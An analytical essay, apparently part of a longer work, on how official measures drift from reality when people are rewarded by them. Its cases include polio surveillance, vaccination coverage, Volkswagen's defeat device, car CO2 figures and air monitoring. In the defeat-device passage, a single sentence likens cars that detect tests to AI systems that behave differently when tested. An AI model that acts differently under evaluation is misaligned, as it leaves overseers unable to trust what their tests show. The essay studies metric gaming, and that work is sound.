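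To raise the AFP rate, a surveillance officer has to report more paralysed children, whereas a New York precinct commander who wanted better figures had to record fewer robberies. An officer can raise stool adequacy, however, by leaving a child out. If one of the three children with inadequate samples was found five weeks after the paralysis began, and the officer drops the case, stool adequacy rises to nine out of 11, or 82%, and the AFP rate falls only to 2.75. The district now meets both targets, but if that child had polio, it has discarded the kind of case that surveillance is meant to find. VanderEnde, Voorman and colleagues (2020), in *New analytic approaches for analyzing and presenting polio surveillance data*, mention this kind of selective reporting as a risk.

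The indicators can still show that a report of zero cases is worthless. Liberia and Sierra Leone both reported no polio in 2015, during the Ebola epidemic. Their AFP rates were only 1.2 and 1.5, and nearly all of that year's stool samples went untested because nobody knew how to make sure they contained no Ebola virus.

### Borno

National averages can hide large local gaps. Kenya met both targets in 2017, but only 36% of its people lived in areas that met them, according to *Surveillance to Track Progress Toward Polio Eradication* (Patel, Diop and colleagues, 2019).

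Smaller areas bring a different problem, because chance has a large effect on their rates. A district with 40,000 children and a true rate of 2 would average 0.8 cases a year. By the Poisson formula used earlier for plane crashes, it would have none in about 45% of years, while a single case would give it a rate of 2.5. VanderEnde and colleagues therefore merged neighbouring districts until each group had more than 200,000 children. With this merging, the share of people in the Republic of the Congo living in places that met both targets rose from 25% to 57%, so many of the apparent gaps there came from small numbers. In the neighbouring Democratic Republic of the Congo, the merged districts showed low AFP rates that the provincial averages had hidden.

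Neither method works in places nobody can enter. In 2016 Nigeria had a non-polio AFP rate of 21.2, more than ten times the target, and 98% stool adequacy. Every state met both targets, and nobody had detected wild polio in the country for two years. Then, in August and September, wild polio cases turned up in Borno, a north-eastern state where insurgents held large areas. Patel and colleagues report that those areas had had no effective surveillance since 2013. Gene sequences indicated that the virus had been spreading undetected for years.

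Borno's scores were probably high because its officers reported so many cases in the places they could reach. Nigeria responded by recruiting informants who lived in the inaccessible areas. A regional commission did not certify Africa free of wild polio until August 2020.

### When the indicators became targets

Outside experts had already found Nigeria's indicators unrealistically good. Between August 2017 and May 2019, experienced surveillance officers from other parts of the country revisited 1,600 children in 16 high-scoring areas. WHO coordinators or their local colleagues had confirmed that each child had AFP and had given samples on time. The visiting officers confirmed AFP in 77% of the children and on-time samples in 79%. In Bayelsa state the figures were 58% and 56%. Many of the children whose AFP they did not confirm had conditions such as malaria, malnutrition or sickle cell disease.

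Some disagreements about timing may be due to poor memory, since the reviewers asked families about dates up to three months earlier. Hamisu and colleagues suggest that officers may also have lacked the skill to determine when paralysis began, deliberately changed dates, or left out cases they had found late. The indicators had counted toward the officers' performance evaluations. Nigeria retrained the officers and reconsidered how much weight to give the indicators. The reported AFP rate fell from 19.6 in 2017 to 10.9 in 2018, and the lower figure was probably more accurate.

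The country would have met the target without the false cases. If 77% of the AFP cases reported nationwide in 2016 were genuine, the rate was still about 16. But an officer can reach a rate of 16 by reporting every child with a limp who comes to the clinic, without asking about paralysed children in distant villages, so the rate no longer measured whether surveillance was finding those children.

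VanderEnde and colleagues therefore looked for implausibly good records. Even an excellent system finds some children late and fails to get samples from others, so they flagged countries where this almost never happened, as well as those that reported suspiciously few older children. Four of the 16 countries that did well on the standard indicators had three flags, compared with one of the 33 that did badly. One would expect this pattern if some of the good scores came from tidied records. The thresholds were arbitrary, though, and an official who knew them could avoid a flag by inventing a few late cases.

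### Sewage and genetic distance

Infected people can shed poliovirus in their stool whether or not they are ill, so sewage tests can detect polio before it has paralysed anyone. Afghanistan, Nigeria and Pakistan had 21 sampling sites between them at the end of 2011 and 185 in 2018. That year some Nigerian sewage samples contained virus descended from the oral vaccine weeks before laboratories confirmed any cases.

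More sampling finds more virus, so the share of samples that test positive is a better guide than the number that do. In Pakistan the number of samples with wild virus fell by only 20% between 2015 and 2016, from 86 to 69. But laboratories tested 648 samples instead of 439, and the positive share fell by almost half, from 19.6% to 10.6%. Sewage test results also depend on where people take the samples. No Nigerian sewage sample had contained wild virus since May 2014, even though the virus was still spreading in Borno.

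Gene sequences can reveal transmission that both searches missed. The region of the poliovirus genome that laboratories sequence changes by roughly 1% a year as the virus spreads. If health workers are finding most chains of infection, each new virus should closely resemble one they found recently. Laboratories call a virus an "orphan" if its sequence differs from those of all earlier samples by at least 1.5%, or about 14 of the 900 or so letters in that region. A difference that large suggests that the virus spread undetected for a year or more. In 2016, three of Nigeria's four wild polio cases involved orphan viruses, compared with one of Pakistan's 20.

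Genetic distance is an unusually good independent check because the virus accumulates mutations as it passes between children, whether or not officials record the infections. But it can't reveal an unreported chain of transmission that dies out before anyone finds a virus from it.

### Fake finger marks

Vaccination counts are much easier to fake. Workers go door to door, giving children drops of vaccine and marking each vaccinated child's little finger with ink. The number of vaccinated children is a *process measure*, a count of actions expected to bring about the result. Because the same worker gives the drops and marks the finger, they can mark a child they haven't vaccinated.

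In August 2025, the Associated Press investigation *The world nearly beat polio* (Cheng and Butt, 2025) described how vaccination campaigns had gone wrong in Pakistan and Afghanistan. Sughra Ayaz, a campaign worker in Pakistan for ten years, told the reporters that some managers instructed workers to mark children as vaccinated when they had not received the vaccine. Internal WHO reviews from as early as 2017 described falsified records, and some workers had reported using more vials than they had received. In Nawzad, Afghanistan, a team covered only half of its area and missed 250 households.

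Jamal Ahmed, WHO's polio director, replied that the programme faced "operational challenges" but had "robust monitoring and evaluation processes", and that its campaigns had protected a great many children. The monitoring worked to the extent that WHO's own reviewers found the false records, but current and former staff told the reporters that senior managers had left the problems unaddressed for years. The interviews and leaked documents establish that workers falsified records in several places, but not how often. Governments can inflate their figures for routine vaccination too.

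A child falsely marked as vaccinated remains unprotected, and if the child is later paralysed, AFP surveillance has a good chance of detecting the case. Whatever campaign workers had recorded, wild polio cases in the two countries rose from five in 2021 to 99 in 2024.

### The latest counts

The Independent Monitoring Board also reviews GPEI's work, without showing the programme drafts in advance. In September 2025 the board's *The Glass Mountain* reported that the virus had returned in 2024 to all the core areas that had apparently been free of it a year earlier. According to the newspaper Dawn, the board thought Pakistan's progress from 2021 to 2023 was probably a by-product of measures against Covid-19. If so, the low counts in those years may have been accurate, but the vaccination campaigns didn't deserve the credit for them.

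| Year | Cases in Afghanistan | Cases in Pakistan | Positive sewage samples, both countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 25 | 74 | 741 |
| 2025 | 21 | 31 | 745 |
| 2026 | 42 (to 25 October) | 12 (to 4 December) | not yet complete |

Cases fell by almost half in 2025, but the number of sewage samples containing wild virus rose very slightly, according to later WHO figures reported by Amu TV (2026). Officials may have tested more samples, or vaccination may have protected more children from paralysis while the virus continued to spread. If the second explanation is right, the case count fairly measured harm to children but overstated progress towards eradication.

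The 2025 count also took a long time to settle. In July 2025 the head of Afghanistan's polio operations told the monitoring board that the low number of cases was his programme's biggest achievement, and the board's report put the country's total for the year at two. By 28 December WHO (2025) had confirmed nine. Early in 2026, according to EMPHNET's *Vaccines are bringing us closer to the eradication of polio* (2026), WHO's director-general told its executive board that there had been 41 cases worldwide in 2025. That was 59% below the 99 cases of 2024. Then more Afghan results arrived, some for children whose paralysis had begun in October or November. By late March WHO (2026) had raised the Afghan total to 21 and the world total to 52, which reduced the fall to 47%.

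Afghanistan has had 42 polio cases so far in 2026 (ABC Color, *Los talibanes vacunan a 12,8 millones de niños contra la polio*, 2026), already double its total for 2025. The Taliban government has not allowed house-to-house vaccination since autumn 2024. Its health ministry reportedly treated some of the cases as only suspected (Khaama Press, *Afghanistan Reports Six New Polio Cases, 2026 Total Reaches 42*, 2026), but WHO counted them. Pakistan has had 12 cases in 2026 (Arab News, *Pakistan confirms 12th polio case of 2026 ahead of nationwide vaccination drive*, 2026), well below its 31 in 2025. Both countries' 2026 totals may still rise as laboratories test more samples.

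The trend over decades is much clearer. GPEI's *Pakistan and Afghanistan unite to protect millions of children* (2026) estimates that the two countries had about 22,000 cases a year in the early 1990s, around 400 times as many as the 54 confirmed so far in 2026. Even if surveillance now missed nine out of ten paralysed children, the fall would be about 98%. The case count is therefore very good evidence that polio has declined enormously, but weak evidence about whether one recent year was better than the last. A count of zero would be credible only if surveillance had been good for several years, including in places like Borno.

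The wild polio count also leaves out children paralysed by vaccine-derived viruses, which emerge when the virus in the oral vaccine mutates and spreads where few people are vaccinated. In 2016 health authorities withdrew one strain from the vaccine, and the outbreaks that followed paralysed more than 3,000 children in over 40 countries. As of 7 October 2026, GPEI's *Polio This Week* (2026) listed 64 vaccine-derived cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo alone, compared with 40 wild cases in Afghanistan and Pakistan combined. AFP surveillance finds both kinds of case and GPEI publishes them, but a government could celebrate the end of wild polio while vaccine-derived polio was still paralysing children.

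The programme may have displaced other care as well. Since 2023 villagers in Pakistan have boycotted vaccination campaigns hundreds of times to demand medicine, food or electricity. Svea Closser, who studies international health at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that people resent the focus on polio when they get so little help with measles and tuberculosis. GPEI estimates that its work has spared 20 million people from paralysis, which probably far outweighs what these communities lost. It is less clear that spending another $1 billion a year on polio would help them more than the services they are asking for.

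## Self-reports and independent surveys: vaccination coverage

Some polio workers in Pakistan marked children's fingers without giving the vaccine, but a separate search for paralysed children could reveal the resulting polio cases. Measures of routine childhood vaccination depend much more on records kept by the people who give the vaccines. Clinics write down the doses they give, district officials add them up, and the health ministry reports a national figure. In the early 2000s Gavi, a partnership that helps lower-income countries pay for vaccines, began paying governments according to these figures. A government could then earn money either by vaccinating more children or by recording vaccinations that never took place.

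Gavi based the payments on DTP3, the third dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). Health agencies often use DTP3 to judge a whole vaccination programme, since a child gets the third dose only if the family keeps returning and the clinic has vaccine each time.

### How coverage can exceed 100%

*Administrative coverage* is the number of doses that clinics recorded, divided by the estimated number of children who should have received them. Suppose a district has 10,000 infants and 8,000 of them get a third dose, so true coverage is 80%. If the clinics record 8,800 doses, administrative coverage is 88%. If officials also estimate that the district has only 8,000 infants, administrative coverage rises to 110%.

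The count of doses can be too high because health workers vaccinate the same child twice, which often happens in mass campaigns, or because they record injections they didn't give. The Center for Global Development's *New Lancet Article about GAVI Shows Need for Improved Monitoring of Immunization* (2008) mentions both problems. The population estimate often comes from an old census; India, for example, last completed one in 2011. If the number of infants grows by 3% a year while officials assume 2%, a true coverage of 80% will look like 88% after ten years, even if nobody cheats.

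In 2015, clinics in Techiman, a municipality in Ghana, recorded 6,723 third doses of a combined vaccine that includes DTP for an estimated 6,630 infants, which is 101% coverage. Coverage for the polio dose given at birth was 168%, perhaps because many mothers from elsewhere gave birth in the town. A survey of 600 children the next year found coverage of 94% and 97% respectively, according to *Immunization dropout rate and data quality among children 12–23 months of age*. Readers can tell that a figure above 100% is wrong, but they might well believe a false figure of 90%. *Estimation of child vaccination coverage at state and national levels in India*, for example, ignored a reported figure of 120% for the state of Chhattisgarh.

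Household surveys like those used to measure child mortality don't need an estimate of the target population. Interviewers typically ask about children aged 12 to 23 months and look at each child's vaccination card. If the family has no card, they ask a parent which vaccines the child has had. Coverage is the share of sampled children who had all three doses, so it can't exceed 100%. The parents also gain nothing from a high figure.

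### Twenty dollars a child

Gavi offered governments $20 for each additional child they reported having vaccinated with DTP3. Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives*, compared official reports with survey-based estimates for 193 countries. The team's institute, IHME, gives these worldwide figures for the period from Gavi's launch in 1999 to 2006:

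| | 1999 | 2006 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official reports | 81% | 90% | +9 points |
| Surveys | 69% | 74% | +5 points |
| Gap | 12 points | 16 points | +4 points |

About 5/9 of the reported gain, or 55%, was therefore real. This estimate is rough because the survey figures' uncertainty ranges overlap (65% to 74% for 2000 and 70% to 77% for 2006).

The 51 countries that received the payments reported vaccinating 13.9 million additional children, but Lim and colleagues estimated from surveys that the true number was 7.4 million, or 53% of that. Their uncertainty range was 5.7 to 9.2 million, or 41% to 66% of the reported number. Gavi paid $290 million, but based on the survey estimates it should have paid $150 million.

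Six countries overstated the number of additional children vaccinated about fourfold, ten others overstated it more than twofold, and 23 overstated it by less than that. Eight countries understated it. Official DTP3 coverage in Niger and Mali was almost 100%, while surveys found it was closer to 50%.

Lim and colleagues also found that the gap was significantly larger when a country was receiving the payments, after allowing for lasting differences between countries and for changes over time that affected all of them. But during an international vaccination campaign in the 1980s, long before Gavi existed, governments had also reported much higher coverage than surveys found, so a target can apparently have this effect without a payment per child. In the University of Washington's announcement of the study, Lim said that nobody knew exactly why the gap was so large. He suggested poor record-keeping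 in clinics, or pressure on health workers to meet their supervisors' targets.

An early critique, the Center for Global Development's *Can the Overestimation of Vaccination Rates Be Better Explained?* (2008), objects that the researchers used complex methods to fill in years without surveys and did not publish a single equation. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether simply comparing the actual surveys with the official figures would have given the same answer.

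### The rewarded vaccine and the others

Even a large gap doesn't show that the money caused it, because clinics may keep poor records and parents may forget injections whether or not anyone is paying. Sandefur and Glassman (2014), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, therefore compared DTP3 with vaccines that earned governments nothing, before and after the payments began. An invented example shows how this works. The figures are the number of points by which official coverage exceeds surveyed coverage:

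| | Before payments | After payments | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded vaccine | 10 | 18 | +8 |
| Unrewarded vaccine | 15 | 18 | +3 |

An outdated census could explain the 3 points of growth that the two gaps share, because officials use much the same population estimate for both vaccines. It can't explain the extra 5 points for the rewarded vaccine. The comparison also removes any constant error in the surveys, but it assumes that nothing else changed for the rewarded vaccine alone, for instance that parents didn't become worse at remembering that one.

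The Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong* reports Sandefur and Glassman's finding that the payments led to a 5% overestimate of DTP3 coverage across 41 African countries. They found a similar pattern in primary schools. Before African governments abolished school fees, official enrolment exceeded surveyed enrolment by 2.4 points. Once governments replaced the fees with a grant for each pupil, the gap grew by roughly 10 points. Sandefur and Glassman attribute these gaps to governments misreporting vaccinations to donors and schools misleading their own governments about pupil numbers.

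A later comparison seems to contradict the result for vaccines. In *Comparison of inflation of third dose diphtheria tetanus pertussis (DTP3) administrative coverage* (2017), Dolan and MacNeil of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) expected to find that countries exaggerated coverage more for DTP3 than for other vaccines, because so many people judged programmes by it. They matched 71 national surveys with administrative figures for the same children. The median gap was 27 points for DTP3 and ranged from 26 to 30 points across all the vaccines they examined. DTP3 coverage was no more inflated than the rest, whether or not countries were eligible for Gavi's support.

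The two findings are compatible. In the invented example, both gaps are 18 points after the payments began, so a researcher who had only the later figures would conclude that the payments made no difference. Dolan and MacNeil looked at 2009 to 2013 and had no figures from before the payments. Staff who exaggerated the figures for one vaccine may also have exaggerated them for others, since they often give several at the same visit, and a comparison between vaccines would then miss part of the payments' effect.

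Still, the CDC comparison makes it unlikely that the payments explain most of the gap. Sandefur and Glassman's 5% is small compared with 27 points, even though the 27 is probably too high. Dolan and MacNeil counted only doses that interviewers had seen on a card, so vaccinated children with missing cards lowered the survey figure. They also found that the gaps for every vaccine were widest in the poorest countries, where censuses and clinic records are likely to be worst.

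### Errors in the surveys

The eight countries that understated their progress gave up money by doing so, which makes their errors hard to explain by greed. The Center for Global Development's critic says that officials in those countries may have been honest but lacked good statistics, or that both the official figures and the survey estimates may contain very large errors.

*Coverage and timeliness of vaccination and the validity of routine estimates* checked a 2014 household survey and administrative figures against a register of the whole population's vaccinations in one area of Kenya. The survey had understated coverage with the third dose of three vaccines by 4% to 7%. The administrative figures were accurate, except that they overstated coverage with the tuberculosis vaccine by 5%. Administrative figures can therefore be more accurate than a survey in a place with good records.

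Surveys can also overestimate coverage. *Did COVID-19 vaccination in Africa progress quicker than we thought?* reports that phone surveys in 36 low- and middle-income countries during the Covid-19 pandemic gave vaccination rates on average 47% higher than the official ones. Markhof and his colleagues ran six experiments in five African countries, changing one feature of the survey at a time. Telling people which answer the interviewers expected made no difference. The choice of respondent did matter, because surveys often interview the head of the household, who is more likely to be an older man. When the researchers made the sample representative, the discrepancy shrank by 42%.

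That still left a gap of 9 percentage points in sub-Saharan Africa, at a time when most countries there had officially vaccinated barely 15% of their people. Markhof thinks much of the remaining error was in the official records, since two-thirds of the region's countries had gone two months or longer without updating them. Surveys of childhood vaccination usually question mothers about their own children, so they don't have the same bias towards older men. But the study shows that official figures are not always too high, even when governments are eager to show progress.

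Errors of this size can't explain the worst cases. Ethiopia's clinics have reported DTP3 coverage above 95% since 2015, while national surveys found 53% in 2016 and 61% in 2019 (Pond, Bekele and colleagues, 2021, *Estimation of Ethiopia's immunization coverage*). Even if these surveys had missed as many children as the one in Kenya did, true coverage would have been below 70%.

### The part that was real

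Lim and colleagues estimate from surveys that worldwide DTP3 coverage rose from 59% in 1986 to 70% in 2000 and 74% in 2006. This progress was real, though governments exaggerated it. Under the four tests for a counterexample, it is a case of partial drift, because people gained by the measure, the measure improved, and an independent check confirms roughly half of the improvement.

It is less clear how much of the real improvement was due to Gavi. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* compares trends in eligible countries with those elsewhere, and repeats the analysis with household surveys so that false reports can't produce the result. It estimates that Gavi's support raised DTP coverage by about 8 points (margin of error 2 to 14) and measles coverage by 11. The measles increase suggests that clinics didn't neglect other vaccines to collect $20 for DTP3, since measles vaccination would then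 probably have lagged behind.

Dykstra, Glassman and colleagues (2015) reached a more negative conclusion in *The Impact of Gavi on Vaccination Rates*. They compared countries just below the income limit for Gavi support with countries just above it, which should otherwise have been similar. Support did not raise vaccination rates for diseases that already had a cheap vaccine, apparently because governments cut back their own efforts. This result comes from middle-income countries near the limit, and the authors say the effect may have been different in the poorest countries.

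The exaggerated part of the gain can do harm if it leads officials to overlook unprotected children. *Routine Vaccination Coverage in Northern Nigeria* reports on surveys of 40 districts at high risk of polio in 2014 and 2015. In the median district, 14% of children had received DTP3, while the national administrative figure was 63%. The researchers had picked districts with problems, so coverage there should have been below the national average. But surveyed coverage also differed substantially from the administrative figures in 38 of the 40 districts. An official with only the clinics' figures would have had little idea where to send more vaccinators.

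### New checks and the latest figures

In *Measurement of immunisation coverage*, a reply to the 2008 study, WHO and UNICEF staff accepted its main lesson, that countries should check their routine figures against surveys from time to time (Burton, Neil and colleagues, 2009). Gavi had tried auditing countries' data in 2002 and 2003. By 2014 it had dropped the payment of $20 a child and tightened the rules for a newer grant that also rewarded performance. Fan and McQueston (2014) list the new conditions in *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification*. A country had to arrange an independent assessment of its administrative data and hold two household surveys every five years. If its coverage estimates differed by more than 5%, it had to explain why and plan how to improve its records.

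These rules don't stop a clinic from recording a dose it never gave, but they make it harder for a government to collect money for that dose. Fan and McQueston thought it was too early to tell whether the rules would also make the records more accurate, and progress seems to have been slow. In 2017, 47% of the countries that Gavi supported reported administrative coverage within 10 percentage points of survey coverage, short of Gavi's 2020 target of 53%. Gavi's *How good quality data is vital to saving lives* (2020) describes the overall difference between the two as stable since 2017.

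Some evidence suggests that official figures became more optimistic after the payments ended. WHO and UNICEF review each government's estimate and publish their own, so the size of their corrections roughly indicates how far they distrust the original. On average, they lowered low-income countries' estimates by less than one point in 1999 and by six points in 2017, according to the Center for Global Development's *Routine Vaccination Data Is Becoming Systematically Biased Toward Optimism*. They lowered more than a quarter of these countries' estimates by at least ten points and raised only 1% by that much. WHO and UNICEF may simply have become stricter. If the bias did grow, though, Gavi's $20 payment can't have been the main reason, and ending it was not enough to fix the problem.

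According to Gavi's *The state of global immunisation in eight charts*, the latest WHO and UNICEF estimates put DTP3 coverage in 2025 at 85% worldwide and 83% in the 57 countries that Gavi supports. The two agencies can correct a government's figure only if they have other data to compare it with, and such data is harder to get now that the main international survey programme has lost most of its American funding. Estimates will probably have to rely more on clinic records. Countdown to 2030, a research collaboration, has been working with Gavi and 26 African countries to find out how complete the countries' records are and, where possible, to compare the results with surveys.

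India pays for its own large survey, whose results came out in June 2026, a month before the new WHO and UNICEF estimates. The Wire, an Indian news site, unfairly compared the agencies' figure of 97% for 2025, which appears to be the share of infants who had a first dose of DTP, with the survey's 82.6% to 87.1%, which is the share of children who had a full set of vaccines. Figures for the same vaccine are more informative. For the first dose of measles vaccine, the agencies' estimate was 98% and the survey's was 91.7%. For the second dose, the figures were 95% and 71.8%. The survey took place in 2023–24, so a year or two of real progress might explain the difference in first doses, but probably not the 23-point difference in second doses.

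## Where and when a measure is taken: air monitors and car tests

Household surveys could expose inflated vaccination figures partly because clinics didn't know which families the interviewers would visit. A carmaker knows years in advance exactly what a laboratory emissions test will involve. Outdoor air monitors are in between. They record what people breathe, whatever its source, but everyone can see where they are. In the United States, polluters can also look up which days many of them will run.

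### Twenty minutes on rollers

New cars have to meet legal limits on pollutants such as nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage the lungs. In Europe, each carmaker also has a target for the average carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of its new cars. The official figures for both come from a laboratory test. The car's wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds, known as a driving cycle, and instruments analyse the exhaust. Every model goes through the same cycle in similar conditions, which makes the results comparable but also predictable.

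The test cycle that Europe used until 2017 lasted about 20 minutes and involved only gentle acceleration. Carmakers could legally prepare for it by charging the battery fully, fitting tyres that roll easily and tuning the engine for the speeds in the cycle. Some of this also saved fuel on ordinary journeys, though usually less than in the test. A driver who repeated the cycle on an empty road, with the same tyres and a full battery, would have got roughly the same result as the laboratory.

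A *defeat device*, by contrast, is software that detects the test and changes how the car runs, so the driver on the empty road would get a much worse result. AI systems that behave differently when tested pose a similar problem. Defeat devices are generally illegal in Europe and the United States, whereas most of the preparation was within the rules.

### Three diesel cars in California

By 2012, road tests in Europe had found high NOx emissions from diesel cars. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, wanted to test diesels sold in the United States to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers who did the tests. It gave West Virginia University about $69,000 for the work (slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

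For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable instruments in three cars and drove the cars over five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road. California's regulator also tested two of the cars in its laboratory. The legal limit for NOx was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

| Car | NOx in the laboratory | NOx on the road |
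|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 g/km, under two-fifths of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | not tested there | within the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the mountain road |

Emissions normally differ somewhat between the laboratory and the road, because hills and traffic make an engine work harder. But the laboratory test included a cold start, which usually raises NOx, while the team began the road tests with warm engines. The warm start should have helped the road results. Car C, which had the same type of exhaust treatment as car B, also met the limit on most of the same routes, so the technology could work outside the laboratory. The team drew no general conclusions about diesels because it had tested only three cars.

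The report didn't name the cars, but in September 2015 WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two high emitters as Volkswagens. Volkswagen had responded to the results with a voluntary recall. Nearly 16 months after the report, the company's engineers admitted to California's regulator that they had used a defeat device. The road tests had not identified the cause of the high emissions. The device's software recognized a test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers.

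The laboratory result was a proxy for clean air, and it badly failed the third test for a counterexample. A regulator could have repeated the laboratory test many times without finding the problem, because a second measurement is useful only if the car can't recognize it. In October 2014, ICCT (2014) published road results for 15 diesel cars from more than 140 hours of driving. A working group was already preparing to add road tests with portable equipment to Europe's approval process, and the EU began requiring them for new models in 2017. Carmakers still know the rules of a road test, but they can't predict all the hills, traffic and weather a car will encounter.

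### Fuel use on paper and on the road

Legal preparation has probably distorted fuel figures for longer than defeat devices distorted NOx figures. ICCT has published comparisons of official and real CO2 emissions since 2012. The latest, *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), used fuel records that German drivers uploaded to Spritmonitor.de. Cars first registered in 2001 emitted 4% more CO2 on the road than their official figures, and those registered in 2016 emitted about 37% more.

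The EU adopted CO2 standards for new cars in 2009. By 2020, the average new car's official emissions had fallen by 26%, but its real emissions had fallen by only 12%. So a little under half of the reported improvement was real, close to the share for vaccination under Gavi's payments.

From 2017 the EU phased in a more realistic laboratory test. For cars registered in 2018, the gap was 30% under the old test and about 8% under the new one. The new test fits Christiano's expectation that people will successfully repair bad proxies for a while. The gap then widened again, to about 12% for cars registered in 2023, although it seems to have stopped growing in 2024.

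Since 2021, the EU has also required carmakers to install a meter in every new car with an engine. It records the fuel the car uses and the distance it travels over its lifetime. Garages download the readings during repairs, and inspectors can do so during roadworthiness tests if the owner agrees. A carmaker can't prepare for this measurement as it would for a test, because the meter records every journey. The latest dataset from the European Environment Agency, published in September 2026, covers about nine million cars.

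The carmakers build these meters and collected all the readings that Díaz and colleagues used, so the drivers' records are a useful check on whether the carmakers made the meters read low. For cars registered in 2023 that run mainly on petrol or diesel, the meters showed a gap of 19%, compared with 12% in the drivers' records. If the meters were rigged, one would expect them to show the smaller gap. The most likely reason for the difference is that the website has mostly private cars, while company cars tend to have larger gaps.

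Díaz and colleagues also estimate that official emissions fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, but real emissions by only 15%. Excluding fully electric cars, the falls were 16% and 1%. The estimates of real emissions probably understate the progress, because the 2018 figures come mainly from drivers' records and the 2023 figures from the meters. If meters had also shown a gap about six points larger than the records did in 2018, real emissions would have fallen by about 19% overall and 6% without electric cars. Even so, most of the official improvement in cars with engines did not happen on the road.

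### Plug-in hybrids

The gap is far larger for plug-in hybrids, which have both an engine and a battery that the driver can charge from a socket. Their official emissions depend on an assumption about how often people will drive on the battery. In simplified form:

official emissions = *u* × *b* + (1 − *u*) × *e*

Here *u* is the assumed share of distance that the car covers mainly on its battery, *b* is its emissions per kilometre over that distance, and *e* is its emissions per kilometre once the battery is empty. Suppose *b* is zero and *e* is 150 grams. If *u* is 80%, the official figure is 30 grams per kilometre. If people use the battery for only 20% of the distance, the car emits 120 grams per kilometre, four times the official figure, even if the laboratory measured *b* and *e* perfectly.

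These shares are realistic. Techno-Science's *Plug-in hybrids*, reporting on a later ICCT study of about 920,000 cars, gives an assumed share of around 80% and an actual share close to 20%. The rules assume a larger *u* for cars with a longer electric range, so a carmaker can improve the official figure by fitting a bigger battery. The study found that drivers of cars with longer ranges actually drove somewhat less on electricity. Between 2021 and 2023, average official emissions fell from 37 to 29 grams per kilometre, while real emissions rose from about 130 to 134. Carmakers did not need to tamper with a test to improve their figures, because the formula assumed more electric driving than their customers did.

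In *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, from September 2026, the campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) analysed the newest meter readings. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emitted an average of 145 grams per kilometre on the road, compared with 24 in official tests. That was only 14% less than the average of 169 for conventional cars. T&E wants stricter rules, but its figures come from the EU's public data.

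The EU changed the assumed share in 2025 and plans another correction for 2027. Carmakers are lobbying to cancel the 2027 correction, and the European Parliament is due to vote on the wider revision of the car CO2 rules in November 2026. The drift was easy to detect once the meters existed, but those who benefit from the old formula can also influence whether it is corrected.

### Air monitors in China

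A monitor beside a busy road would have recorded the extra NOx from Volkswagen's diesels, although it could not have traced the gas to Volkswagen. The main advantage of outdoor monitors is that a city can't lower their readings by moving pollution from an inspected source to an uninspected one, as long as the wind carries pollution from both to the monitor.

In China, local officials' promotion depends partly on meeting targets, which came to include air pollution. Until about 2012, local environmental bureaus collected the pollution readings and sent them to the central government, which did not validate them. Officials could leave out very polluted hours or report a lower number. Public doubts grew after 2008, when the US embassy in Beijing began publishing its own hourly readings, which were typically higher than the official ones.

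The central government then connected monitoring stations to a network that transmitted their readings in real time. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020) compared readings before and after the exact date of the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. They studied PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, because the stations kept the same instruments and method for measuring it. Weather and industry rarely change much overnight across so many cities, so a sudden jump in readings at the switch would suggest that the earlier figures had been too low.

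Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre. The average after the switch was 99.5, so roughly a third of the pollution had been missing from the reports. Independent satellite measurements of how much sunlight particles block on its way to the ground did not jump when the stations switched, which shows that the reports had changed and the air had not.

Cities could switch before the central government's deadline, so an official might have picked a season when pollution was falling to hide the jump. That would make 35 micrograms an underestimate. The new system also required readings for at least 20 hours a day instead of 12, so some of the earlier underreporting may have come from missing hours of data rather than false numbers. In a separate analysis of 74 cities, the American Economic Association notes, over 70% of the estimates were positive, so the problem was not confined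 to a few cities. Greenstone and colleagues found more underreporting in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air.

The satellite data also show a downward trend in haze between 2011 and 2016, so China's air seems to have improved. But average reported PM10 rose significantly in 2012 and 2013, as accurate readings replaced understated ones. Anyone who relied on the official figures alone would have concluded that the air was getting worse. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose sharply after the switch, so people may have been protecting themselves too little while pollution was underreported. The government was also publicizing the dangers of pollution at the time, however, which could account for some of the searches.

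### Every sixth day

American monitors have a different weakness. Under the Clean Air Act, many stations record particles only once every six days, on dates the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes each year. Law in Action's *When the Cat's Away the Mice Pollute* reports that 30% to 50% of about 1,200 stations followed this schedule between 2001 and 2013.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to show that the air was significantly worse on the five unmonitored days of each six-day cycle. Monitored days fall equally often on every day of the week, and neither weather nor working hours follow a six-day cycle, so the pattern is hard to explain except as a response to the monitoring schedule. The difference was largest when pollution was high and an area was in danger of breaking the legal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days,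 which suggests that local governments helped to coordinate the reductions.

The instruments may have been accurate. Suppose one day in six is monitored, and the air contains 10 micrograms of particles on monitored days and 11 on the other five. The official average is 10, but the true average is about 10.8. The official trend would still be right unless polluters became better at timing their emissions.

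Regulators could keep the same number of monitored days but choose them at random, which helps only if the penalty is high enough. Suppose a factory pays $1,000 a day to run cleanly, and a dirty reading would cost it $9,000. If a published schedule monitors one day in six, the factory runs cleanly only on that day. With random days, the expected penalty for polluting is $9,000 ÷ 6 = $1,500 every day, so it runs cleanly all the time. But if a dirty reading costs only $3,000, the expected penalty falls to $500 and the factory never runs cleanly, so people lose the one cleaner day in six that the published schedule would have given them. Continuous monitors avoid this problem because they cover every day.

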